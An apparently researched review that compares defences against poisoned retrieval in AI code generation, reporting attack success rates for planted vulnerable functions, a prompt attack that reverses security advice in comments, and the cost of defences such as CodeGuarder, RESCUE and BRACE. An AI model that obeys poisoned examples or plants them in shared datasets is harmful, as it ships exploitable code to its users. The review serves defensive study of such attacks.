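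The paper also reports relative improvements of 31.53% when the attacker knew the request and planted five vulnerable functions for it, and 21.91% when the attacker did not know the request. Poisoning lowers the starting rate, so the same gain in percentage points is a larger relative improvement. The larger percentages therefore don't necessarily mean that CodeGuarder protected more programs than it did without poisoning.

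The ratings came from a pattern-based detector supplied with CyberSecEval, the benchmark that provided the requests. Lin and colleagues cite a precision of 96%, meaning that nearly everything the detector flags is vulnerable, but precision doesn't measure how many vulnerable programs it misses. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on a different dataset, where the detector missed 122 of 400 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged 191 of 400 safe ones. It probably does better on CyberSecEval, since its rules were written for that benchmark.

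### CodeGuarder against functions built for an attack

Gadey and colleagues tested CodeGuarder independently. They added it to their own system and repeated their attack with the same 85 poisoned functions, which they had built without knowledge of the defence.

| Model | Attack success without CodeGuarder | Attack success with CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 34 of 85 (40%) |
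| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 (93%) | 60 of 85 (71%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 51 of 85 (60%) |

For Code Llama, 84 of the 85 poisoned functions still reached the prompt, so the improvement came almost entirely from how the model used them. The second judge from the earlier comparison found the chosen weakness in 61% of Qwen's 85 programs with CodeGuarder, down from 100% without it. The two judges disagreed about how many programs were weak, but they found similar reductions with the defence, of 34 and 33 programs.

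The effect varied by weakness and by model. Code Llama's command injections fell from five out of five cases to two, while DeepSeek-Coder's stayed at five. Cross-site scripting fell from six cases to one with Qwen, but only from ten to nine with Code Llama. Gadey and colleagues suggest that models sometimes mention the advice or add a superficial check but keep the dangerous code path.

Code Llama wrote 25 weak programs in its clean run. Poisoning added 54, and CodeGuarder removed 19, equal to about a third of the number added. The researchers did not run CodeGuarder with harmless examples, where it might also have reduced the 25, so the effect of poisoning with CodeGuarder in place is unknown.

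The test may have favoured the defence, because the poisoned functions and CodeGuarder's standard advice both came from ReposVul. Some of the advice may therefore have described the fixes that the attackers had undone. Lin and colleagues avoided this overlap in their own tests because it would have made the poisoning easier to defend against.

CodeGuarder also increased the average number of tokens per request from 1,238 to 2,236, and the time from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds. The answers became about three times as long.

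### A simpler prompt can do as well

*RESCUE* (2025) describes a related system that supplies written security guidelines with examples of secure code. It uses program slicing, which cuts an example down to the lines that matter for a particular operation. In the paper's tests, slicing helped the system find relevant advice and reduced the number of tokens. No published study appears to have tested RESCUE with a poisoned store.

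Xu and colleagues compared RESCUE and CodeGuarder on 119 ordinary tasks without poisoned examples. Each task has separate tests for whether a program works and whether it is secure. Six open models each made ten attempts at every task. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks where at least one program passed both tests.

| Guidance | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 49.7% |
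| A plain request for secure code | 80.8% | 61.9% |
| CodeGuarder | 76.6% | 58.1% |
| RESCUE | 78.4% | 64.7% |
| BRACE | 78.9% | 69.6% |

The plain request did better than CodeGuarder on all six models, although for some models the difference was only one task. CodeGuarder's advice made the code more secure, but fewer programs worked. The comparison may be a little unfair to CodeGuarder, because its collection of advice doesn't cover Go or JavaScript, which some of the tasks used.

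BRACE, the researchers' own method, asks a model to list the types of weakness that a request might lead to, looks these up in the official CWE catalogue, and adds the descriptions and recommended safeguards to the prompt. Relevance seems to matter, as it did for the counter-prompt. On a different set of tasks, 91.2% of programs were rated safe with BRACE, compared with 44.2% when the researchers substituted random weaknesses and 54.9% when they asked the model to review and repair its own draft.

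Newer models seem to respond better to a plain request for secure code. Xu and colleagues tested six commercial models in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The average share of programs rated safe was 21.8% without guidance, 84.3% with a request for secure code and 95.4% with BRACE. Some of the tasks explicitly asked for unsafe functions, which partly explains the low starting rate. A small model trained on the same dataset rated the programs, and a program could be rated safe even if it did not work.

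These results suggest that current models can often avoid a weakness but need a reminder to do so. They don't show that a reminder would be enough when the prompt also contains a poisoned function that looks like a finished answer. BRACE may help in that situation because it identifies the risks from the request alone, before the model receives any retrieved code. A poisoned example therefore could not influence the list of risks, although it could still influence the program.

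### Secure code that does not work

A defence can appear to improve security by making a model write broken programs. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, an audit published in January 2026, checked three older methods for this problem. SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, SafeCoder fine-tunes the model on secure code, and PromSec keeps rewriting the prompt until a scanner finds no weaknesses.

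The audit tested two changes to the prompts. One reversed security advice in comments, for example by changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". The other reworded comments as a beginner's informal questions. The table gives the share of expected programs that passed both functional and security tests.

| Method | Original prompts | Reversed advice | Beginner's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
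| SVEN | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

The rates were very low even before the prompts changed, though scanner results gave a different impression. With the reversed advice, the scanner CodeQL rated 99.4% of PromSec's programs secure, but 70.8% of them did not work.

The audit's abstract gives higher rates under attack, from 3% to 17%. These come from a combined count that was supposed to include only code that passed all three security checks and the tests, so they should not exceed the share that passed the tests. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the combined figures under attack are identical to those from one of the checks, a GPT-4o judge, so the test results in the table are more reliable.

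None of these methods was tested against poisoned retrieval, and the underlying models are several years old. The audit is more useful as a warning about measurement. Gadey and colleagues did not run the generated programs, and their judge counted incomplete ones as free of the chosen weakness, so some of CodeGuarder's apparent successes could be programs that no longer performed the requested task. This concern is reasonable because Xu and colleagues measured a drop in working programs.

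### Comparing and combining the defences

| Defence | Threat in the test | Measured cost | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-prompt (Wu and colleagues) | Malicious code attached to a useful tool by a banner | Less reuse of harmless code; no significant fall in tasks submitted | Copies on at most 1.3% of the main tasks |
| CodeGuarder (Gadey and colleagues) | A chosen weakness inside the requested function | 81% more tokens and 77% more time | Attack success of 40% to 71% |
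| RESCUE (Xu and colleagues) | Ordinary tasks, no poisoning | Working programs down from 81.1% to 78.4% | No result for poisoned code |
| SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec (*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*) | Misleading comments, no retrieval | 19% to 76% of expected programs did not work | 1.3% to 4.8% of programs secure and working |

These figures do not show that the counter-prompt is a better defence than CodeGuarder. The counter-prompt only had to get the model to leave out code that the task did not need, whereas CodeGuarder had to get it to replace a necessary operation with a safer one while the prompt contained a complete example of the unsafe version. The tests also used different models, tasks and definitions of success.

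A team could put both kinds of guidance in the same prompt, since they deal with different payloads, but none of these studies tested that combination. The advice to write only necessary code might conflict with the advice to add checks, so a useful test would include tasks where a decorator or helper function provides the security.

The source of the advice needs protection too. CodeGuarder builds its collection from a public dataset of vulnerabilities and fixes, the kind of source that Gadey and colleagues assume an attacker can contribute to. A false fix in that dataset could be given to the model as security advice, and the model might give it more weight than an ordinary example. Counter-prompts written by the operator and plain requests for secure code don't have this problem.
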